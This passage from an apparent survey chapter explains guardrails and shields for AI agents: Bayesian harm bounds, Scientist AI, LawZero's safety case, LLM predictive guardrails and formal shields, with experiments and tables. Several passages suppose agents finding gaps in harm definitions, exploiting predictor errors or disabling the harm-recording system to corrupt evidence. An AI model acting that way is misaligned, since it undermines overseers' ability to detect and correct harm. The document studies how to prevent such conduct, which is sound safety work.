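where τ\* is the true theory and *x* is the situation together with the proposed action. The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. The theory that the rule picks then has no more weight than the true one but at least as large a product, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

This bound assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that no two are identical, and that the true one has a prior weight above zero. It doesn't establish how many observations are enough. If a live service does use the database, the estimate of 0.2 is far too low until there is enough evidence to rank the third theory first.

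An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. The bound for dependent data uses the plausible set. If α < δ · P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(*H* | *x*, τ\*) ≤ the highest P(*H* | *x*, τ) in the plausible set

for every action at every time step. There is no need to wait for enough data, and the theories don't have to be distinct, but the true one still needs some prior weight.

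The proof depends on how far bad luck can reduce the true theory's weight. Bengio and colleagues show that one divided by this weight is never expected to rise, like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays at or above δ times its starting value, which is enough to keep the theory in the plausible set.

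This guarantee requires a very small α. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005, and a theory with 1/2000 of the total weight can then block an action. The product rule also has a version for dependent data, but it divides the product by δ · P(τ\*). With these values, the example's product of 0.05 would become a bound of 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

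### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives an uncertain reward. Each of the ten arms had ten features, each either present or absent. The agent could see the features but did not know which ones increased the reward. This gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, which all had the same prior weight and were few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

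The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward went above a limit, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The agent favoured arms that it expected to give high rewards, so its goal conflicted with its safety.

The team ran 10,000 episodes with several thresholds *C*, the riskiest of which was 0.1, and compared four estimates of harm:

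- The "cheating" guardrail knew the true theory. It had almost no deaths at low thresholds but many at 0.1. This is no surprise, since 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of harm give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.
- The guardrail that used the posterior average had no deaths at low thresholds. It had frequent deaths at higher ones and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
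- The plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain.
- The product rule, used here although the data were not independent, was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

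For middling values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer caution to averaging. But averaging should do well in this setting, because the team drew the true theory at random from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the average correct in the long run. Caution would matter more if the prior gave the true theory too little weight, which the experiment did not test.

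The team also checked how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only if α is below about 0.001. In practice, the estimate was usually high enough at much larger values of α, but most of those successes came from fairly safe actions. When an action had a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, which is the error that matters most.

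### A predictor without goals as the guardrail

Outside such small problems, something has to estimate these probabilities, and a large language model is the obvious candidate. But developers train language models to imitate people and to produce answers that human raters like. A model that learned its own goals from this training might approve a dangerous action because the action served those goals.

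*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, to estimate the probability of harm. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When a separate agent proposes an action, Scientist AI calculates the probabilities of various harms, and a guardrail allows the action only if they are within limits that people have set. *Introducing LawZero*, a post on Bengio's website, compares Scientist AI to a psychologist who studies a sociopath without behaving like one.

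Several design choices are meant to keep the predictor from becoming an agent. Its training objective is fixed and doesn't depend on interacting with the real world, and it keeps no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election prediction that changes how people vote, it can answer as if it had no influence on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the predictor closer to the right probabilities. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception when trained with more compute.

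### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Bengio, published a formal argument for this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous when used behind its guardrail.

The argument relies on two features of the training. Developers first relabel the data to separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". The predictor can then learn from a text full of threats or lies by explaining why people wrote it, instead of imitating it. The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never favors a predictor because of the effects its answers had on the world, though the predictor still learns to forecast those effects.

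The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system takes the action with the probability if it doesn't. It blocks the action if taking it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by at least a set threshold. An action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.8. A threshold of 1 would block the first action and allow the second, although the second adds far more risk in absolute terms, so the designer has to consider how high the risk already is. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Where it isn't, Bengio and colleagues say that the system needs a safe default action.

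This rule is closer to the average than to the cautious theory. The predictor is meant to estimate the posterior probability of harm, which is about 0.10 in the database example. The rule is cautious because it uses a low threshold and allows for the predictor's errors.

The main theorem concerns the whole deployment. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than an acceptable amount. At any point in training,

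probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*\_bad · *R*\_shell

*R*\_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *C*\_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group is dangerous, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

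The mathematics is simple given these two quantities, so the argument depends on whether they are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C*\_bad to be small because no training signal points towards harmful predictors. For *R*\_shell, they give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake had an independent 1% probability, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

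They call that figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the mistakes as independent. A single false belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes always occurred together, the probability would be 1%. A predictor could acquire such a belief without a hidden goal.

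Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. They report no experiments, but they propose training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's research page lists one experiment on a related question, though it did not involve a guardrail. Language models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could often identify with perfect accuracy which sentence they had been reading when the experimenters disturbed their internal activity. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to recognise that it is in training.

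The safety case excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data or compute, and attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. It also has to assume that many individually acceptable actions don't add up to an unacceptable risk. If 200 actions each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases added together, the odds of harm would be multiplied by about seven.

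### If the true theory is missing

The 2024 bounds apply only if the prior gives the true theory nonzero probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, argues that this assumption is circular. Checking it for an agent acting in the open world would require knowing that the list of theories already describes the world well enough, which is most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

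Bengio and colleagues give an example of a posterior failing to converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior contains only two theories, one that heads comes up 60% of the time and one that it comes up 40% of the time. However many tosses there are, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

An approximately correct theory may be good enough for everyday predictions, since for independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. But harm is often rare, and a theory can predict ordinary events very well while being wrong about accidents.

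Another reply is to include so many theories that the true one must be among them. As with the pessimistic imitator, α then has to be tiny, and strange theories in the plausible set can block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, which would give the guardrail evidence against theories that wrongly predict harm. They leave open how much this would help.

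### Defining harm and recording it

The guardrail needs data on which outcomes were harmful, but not a formal definition of harm. The 2024 paper leaves collecting that data to future work. A developer could instead describe harm in ordinary language and let the posterior cover several interpretations. If the instruction is "don't lose anyone's work", the interpretations might differ on whether a colleague's unmerged branch counts as work. The cautious rule would use the stricter interpretation, which protects the branch, as long as it was plausible.

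Bengio and colleagues admit in the 2026 paper that writing a definition that withstands optimisation might amount to solving the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They reply that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor is never trained to satisfy it. This is a good answer for the predictor but less reassuring for the agent, which may keep training behind the guardrail and find gaps in the definition, as the Road Runner agent found gaps in its blocker.

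An agent could also interfere with the record of harm. Suppose that *H* is true under one theory when harm occurs, and under another when someone records harm. Both theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so ordinary data can't favour the correct one. If the agent disables the recording system, the new data will support the wrong theory, because the observations will match the records rather than the harm that occurred.

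The cautious rule works better than averaging here. Suppose the "records" theory has a weight of 0.99 and the "occurs" theory has a weight of 0.01. Disabling the system has zero probability of harm under the first theory and a probability of 0.9 under the second. The average is only 0.009, but the cautious estimate is 0.9 if α is at most 0.01. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering itself is harmful under the correct theory. It has to block that attempt, because the evidence is corrupt afterwards.

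### The cost and accuracy of real predictions

The team could list 1,024 theories of a bandit, but nobody can list every theory of a company's computer network. Bengio and colleagues propose to train neural networks to approximate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before the agent acts. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data. But the guardrail must also find the plausible set, which the 2024 paper describes as much harder to approximate than the posterior. An agent could also exploit errors in the networks by learning which actions are more dangerous than they estimate.

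In the forum post introducing the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that getting a system to make these estimates is the hard part. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends backing up the Scientist AI with partly independent controls, which would help if its estimates were wrong.

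Probabilistic shields, covered in the next section, avoid choosing between theories by assuming a known model of the environment. Developers have also built simpler guardrails in which a language model predicts an action's consequences, without a set of theories or a bound. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four models, each acting as both agent and predictor. The guardrail blocked actions that the predictor rated too risky and prompted the agent to revise them. These are the results on office-style digital tasks, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

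| Model | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but the guardrail used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks that Gemini finished with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, while the other three models did worse with the guardrail than without it, some slightly and others clearly. When the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor and whether to follow its advice, safety on the digital tasks fell for two of the four models.

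Zhao and colleagues also compared predictions with what happened in recorded runs. Several of the seven predictors they tested missed many more risks in later steps than in the current one. The predictors' overall accuracy did not reflect this, because most steps are harmless and a predictor can score well while missing the dangerous ones.

The safety gains did not always come from good predictions. When the team replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is weak evidence that a guardrail judges actions well.

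In a final test, the team replaced the predictor with a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where they ran each action to see its effect. Qwen scored 84.7 on safety, about the same as with the model's own predictions, and still broke rules later in the task. Knowing the immediate result of each action did not prevent harm that developed over several steps.

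## Shields computed from a model of the environment

An action can cause no immediate harm and still leave an agent unable to avoid harm later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop. A shield is a filter that keeps the agent out of situations where harm has become unavoidable. A designer supplies a formal safety requirement and a model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the situations from which the agent can still stay safe.

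### From a requirement to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to learn how to use as little energy as possible. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. The valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

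The designer first writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The third part, for example, means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The method handles only *safety* requirements, under which something bad must never happen. Any violation of such a requirement shows up after a finite number of steps. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is not a safety requirement, because the agent could always finish later.

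Software translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks what the rules depend on, such as how long ago the valve moved. The automaton enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule.

The designer also needs a model of the tank. The model has to include everything that could happen, but not the probabilities. With the valve open, the level may stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it may stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre a second.

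The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome that the model permits, and the agent loses if it reaches an error state. Starting from all the other states, the algorithm removes every state in which each of the agent's actions could lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The states that are left form the *winning region* *W*, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows

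allowed(*s*) = { *a* : every possible outcome of *a* in *s* lies in *W* }

In the tank, this rule prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level to 100 or more. The agent also can't close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

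Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield prevents every violation if the model is correct. They also proved that it blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. How often anyone took the action in the past does not matter. In the warehouse example, a shield could allow the rare emergency stop and block the common shortcut if someone had included the pedestrian walkway in the requirement.

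The guarantee fails if the model leaves out something the environment can do. Suppose the inlet can actually deliver 3 litres a second. When the level rises by 3, which the model rules out, the algorithm counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. The agent then learns as if the other actions did not exist. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This also works for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

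With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces an action. One option is to punish the agent for its original choice, which discourages such choices but may not eliminate them. Another is to credit the original choice with the reward the replacement earned, but the agent may then keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because they turn out well. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

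The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two areas of a grid without hitting a wall or another moving robot. Of the agents they compared, only the one that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishments found the best route.

In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. The car's shield took two seconds to compute because its model included only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model of the environment the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation.

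### Accepting a small risk

The original kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, it could block almost every action. Probabilistic shields allow some risk, so they use a model with probabilities. This model, a Markov decision process, lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action.

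Suppose a robot has to cross two halls and then go down a ramp. In each hall, it can take a wet shortcut, where it falls 10% of the time, or a dry detour, where it never falls. It also falls 10% of the time on the ramp, which it cannot avoid. The structure and probabilities come from an example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026).

The algorithm works backwards from the end. For each action, it calculates the probability of a fall if the robot takes that action and is as careful as possible afterwards:

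risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

Here *V*(*s*′) is the lowest risk the robot can achieve from the next state *s*′, and it equals 1 if the robot has fallen.

| Place | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Go down | 0.10 |
| Second hall | Detour | 0.10 |
| Second hall | Shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 |
| First hall | Detour | 0.10 |
| First hall | Shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 |

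The simplest probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. A threshold of 0.15 would block both shortcuts, and 0.2 would allow them. A threshold of 0.05 would block every action, even on the ramp. When no action meets the threshold, the shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) allows only the least risky actions.

An earlier version compares each action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested it on the game PAC-MAN and on a simulated warehouse, looking ten steps ahead. As Heck and colleagues formulate it, this shield allows an action if its risk multiplied by a number δ is no more than the lowest achievable risk. With δ at 0.5, an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so both shortcuts pass. But if the safest action has no risk, only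 actions without risk can pass, whatever the value of δ.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal without sliding into lava, and had a 10% chance of sliding north or south on slippery tiles. Over five training runs for each setting, both shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but fell into the lava throughout training.

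In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield had a threshold of zero and accounted for the opponent's worst-case moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded one.

Both tests were close to ideal for a shield. Software generated the shield's model from the grid's definition, so the model matched the grid exactly. The tool also has to store every state separately, which limits it to small environments.

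### What a threshold on each action guarantees

A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot can take both shortcuts, because each has a risk of 0.19 if the robot is careful afterwards. But the robot takes the second shortcut after the first, so its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. Over a long task, the total risk can exceed the threshold by much more, as with the exploding bandit, where actions that each passed a 10% threshold still led to many deaths.

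To allow one shortcut in either hall but never both, the shield has to remember what the robot did earlier. Heck and colleagues describe an *optimistic* shield that keeps a running total of avoidable risk:

incurred risk = Σ P(reaching step *k*) · [risk(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ) − *V*(*s*ₖ)]

If the overall limit is 0.2 and the unavoidable risk is 0.1, the robot can take on at most 0.1 of additional risk. The first shortcut adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

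Their *pessimistic* shield starts from the total risk of the most reckless robot, 0.271, and blocks risky actions until careful ones have brought the total down to the limit. It makes the robot take the detour in the first hall, which lowers the total to 0.19, and then allows the shortcut in the second.

Both shields keep to the limit here, but Heck and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a limit can require a shield to interfere with some agents that would have respected it anyway. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which this happens.

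Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the east or west wing of a building. In each wing, one action is harmless and another is certain to cause harm, and the overall probability of harm must not exceed 50%. A robot that would cause harm in only one wing is within the limit, but a robot that would cause harm in both is not. When a robot in the east wing is about to cause harm, the shield cannot tell what the robot would have done in the west wing, so it must either block an acceptable robot or let an unacceptable one through.

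The optimistic shield allows harm in both wings, so it never interferes with an acceptable robot but doesn't guarantee the limit. The pessimistic shield blocks harm in both, which guarantees the limit but is stricter than necessary. The example also shows that an overall limit can provide little protection, since this one permits a robot that deliberately causes harm half the time.

As a compromise, Heck and colleagues build shields gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add one choice at a time from an agent's records. After each addition, they recalculate the worst total risk that the shield permits and keep the new choice only if that total is within the limit. The result depends on the order in which they add choices. If the harmful action in the east wing comes first, it uses up the whole risk allowance, and the one in the west wing stays blocked.

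A shield can also grow after the agent starts working, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could give the whole allowance to whichever wing the robot had entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. The additive shield limits only how much risk each choice adds. Heck and colleagues built the constructed shield from records. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

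| Task | Limit | Harm with no shield | Classical shield | Additive shield | Constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

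In the power management task, the additive shield blocked almost nothing and left the risk at 48 times the limit. In the corridor, it was as strict as the classical shield. It did best in the larger drone task, where it allowed more choices than the constructed shield and resulted in less harm. But the additive shield comes with no guarantee, so a designer could not have relied on this result in advance.

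The constructed shields need a lot of data. In most tasks, they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. Speed is less of a problem, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second. The guarantee depends on every probability in the model being right, and the largest model had 87,000 states.

### Transition probabilities estimated from data

Other shields also depend on a known model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, tested such a shield on models with 81 to about 100,000 states and safety limits from 0.1% to 5%. In most real settings, however, someone has to estimate the model's probabilities from a limited number of trials.

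Treating the observed frequencies as exact is risky. If an action causes a fall 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that 20 trials will include no falls, and in that case a shield based on those trials would rate the action as perfectly safe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a confidence interval. By its formula, ten trials without a fall give an upper limit of 31% on the probability of a fall, at 95% confidence. The limit drops to 3.6% after 100 such trials and 0.4% after 1,000. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, the method divides the allowed error among them, which makes each one wider. In a model with 1,000 transitions, the upper limit after 1,000 trials without a fall would be 1.1%. The shield then calculates risk using the worst probabilities within the intervals, much as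 the Bayesian guardrail uses the most alarming plausible theory.

Their shield also tracks a risk budget. Before each action, the agent must state what its budget would be in every possible next state. The shield allows the choice if the average of these budgets, under the worst permitted probabilities, is no higher than the current budget. In the coin-toss example, a robot with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the east wing and 0 to the west. Because the robot commits to these budgets before the toss, the shield has the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this shield keeps every agent within the limit while leaving every safe policy available.

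The experiments compared the robust shield with one based on observed frequencies, using two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. Each shield learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shield often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit. The robust shield stayed within the limit and earned less at first, then approached the results of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

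Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions can occur, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the experiments used a simulator.

### A prior that overstates risk

Without a simulator, an agent has to learn the probabilities by acting, and which actions it tries depends on its initial beliefs. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) studies how much these beliefs matter. Its agent starts with a Dirichlet prior, which works like a count of imaginary past observations, and adds one to the count for each real outcome. For each action, the agent estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, adds a margin for uncertainty, and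 rejects the action if the sum exceeds a limit. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

The test was a grid of 400 squares, where a narrow bridge between unsafe squares led to the goal. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and it could see two steps ahead. Each action worked as intended 96% of the time, and each of the four possible wrong outcomes had a probability of 1%. Mitta and colleagues tried three priors:

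- The uninformative prior had a count of 1 for every outcome, so it gave each wrong outcome a probability of 20%.
- The cautious prior had a count of 12 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of the others, which put each wrong outcome at 6.25%.
- The accurate prior had a count of 96 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of the others, which matched the true 1%.

These are averages over ten agents.

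| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Bridge crossings | Unsafe endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Cautious | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| No filter, only a penalty | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the uninformative prior and a 1% limit, the agent crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes. When it first saw an unsafe square nearby, every action seemed equally risky and over the limit, so it picked one at random. If the action didn't take it closer to danger, that action's estimated risk fell slightly, and the agent chose it on every later visit because it looked safest. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay on the same square until it slipped off.

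An agent would need 95 trials without a given slip to lower its estimate of that slip's probability from 20% to 1%. The filter blocks those trials, so the agent can't correct the error. The strict limit also did not make this agent safer, since 28% of its episodes ended unsafely, compared with 11% when the limit was 33%.

Overstating the risk can still help when there is a safe way around. The agent with the cautious prior kept one square further from danger than the one with the accurate prior. It crossed the bridge almost as often, and far fewer of its episodes ended unsafely. But this result did not hold when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves. With the same prior and the same 1% limit, the agent crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, compared with 444.7 times when the limit was 33%.

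An agent that must stay safe while learning cannot explore everything, so they consider it reasonable for some good actions to go untried. But most of the apparent danger here came from the prior. As with the Bayesian guardrail, human demonstrations could help correct the prior without risk to the agent.

### Filters for continuous control

Robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so engineers can't list every state. They often use a *control barrier function* instead, a formula *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows *h* to fall only at a rate proportional to its current value:

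d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ*h*

Suppose *h* is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and κ is 0.5 per second. The robot can then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the agent asks for a higher speed, the filter reduces it to the limit. Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. Distance is enough for a robot that can stop instantly, but for a heavy vehicle *h* must also account for the room it needs to brake.

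A *predictive safety filter* solves a short planning problem for each proposed action, as Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. It checks whether some sequence of later actions would satisfy all the constraints and end in a state that engineers know to be safe. If no such sequence exists, the filter substitutes a nearby action for which one does. SOOPER, described earlier, is similar but relies on one fixed policy to take over.

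Zhong and colleagues combine a hard shield with a learned model that predicts progress and collisions. The learned model only ranks the actions the shield allows, so its mistakes can't make the robot break the shield's constraints. If the shield allows none of the candidate actions, the robot stops, backs up, looks for a new plan or calls a person, in that order.

In 600 simulated episodes, this system completed 7 percentage points more tasks than the shield alone. The share of collisions that the model failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. At that rate, the model would be dangerous as the only filter, but it is useful for choosing among actions that the shield has already checked. The shield can also miss hazards, such as a load that changes how the robot brakes or an obstacle that its sensors can't detect.

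### Filters on learned world models

Some robots plan with a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how that list will change. A safety filter can use the same latent, but it cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one if the compression has discarded the difference between them.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how many safe actions a filter has to refuse for this reason. They group recorded actions with similar latents and similar movements into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose the records fall into three cells:

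| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells B and C to stop all ten unsafe actions, so it also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones. Mootz and colleagues proved that any filter of this kind that stops every unsafe action in the records must refuse a share of the safe actions at least as large as the overlap. Refusing cell B blocks 30 safe actions to stop one unsafe action. Allowing cell B would reduce the refusals to 10 safe actions and give a miss rate of 10%.

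The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with an extra block that was placed at random and visible only in the camera images. The filter checked five pushes at a time, and if it rejected them, the ball braked. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

They compared three latents: one from an ordinary world model, one from a world model that also learned to predict safety, and one from a separate encoder that learned only from safety labels. For each latent, they trained a classifier to score how dangerous an action was and set the threshold by *conformal calibration*. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes, ranked these actions by score, and refused any new action that scored at least as high as the 11th lowest. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance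 of passing.

The first four columns of results come from recorded actions and pairs of test scenes. The last two come from runs in which a planner steered the ball.

| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Missed dangers from the block | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
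| World model with safety training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 72% | 7% |
| No filter | – | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |

The two scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model's filter failed to distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. The images showed the block, but the latent didn't retain that information, probably because the model had learned only to predict its own latents and the ball's movements. The separate encoder did retain it. With that encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter and had far fewer collisions. It had more collisions than with the other two filters, but those often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

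The trained filters refused a much smaller share of safe actions than the size of the overlap, because a classifier can separate actions within a cell and each filter was allowed to miss about 2% of the dangers. The overlap also depends on how finely one divides the latent. With 200 groups instead of 100, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore better for comparing latents than for predicting how many safe actions a deployed filter will refuse.

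All three filters missed about 2% of dangers overall, as the calibration guaranteed. But the ordinary world model's filter missed 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused, and its average stayed low only because it performed well near walls. The guarantee also covers only actions like the random ones in the records. A planner proposes different actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to those actions for future work.

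## Constrained decoding of actions and tool calls

A shield chooses among complete actions. A language model writes its tool calls in small pieces, so a designer can also constrain a call while the model is writing it. This technique, called constrained decoding, guarantees that the finished call has a permitted form, but it can change which call the agent makes, sometimes for the worse.

### Masking one token at a time

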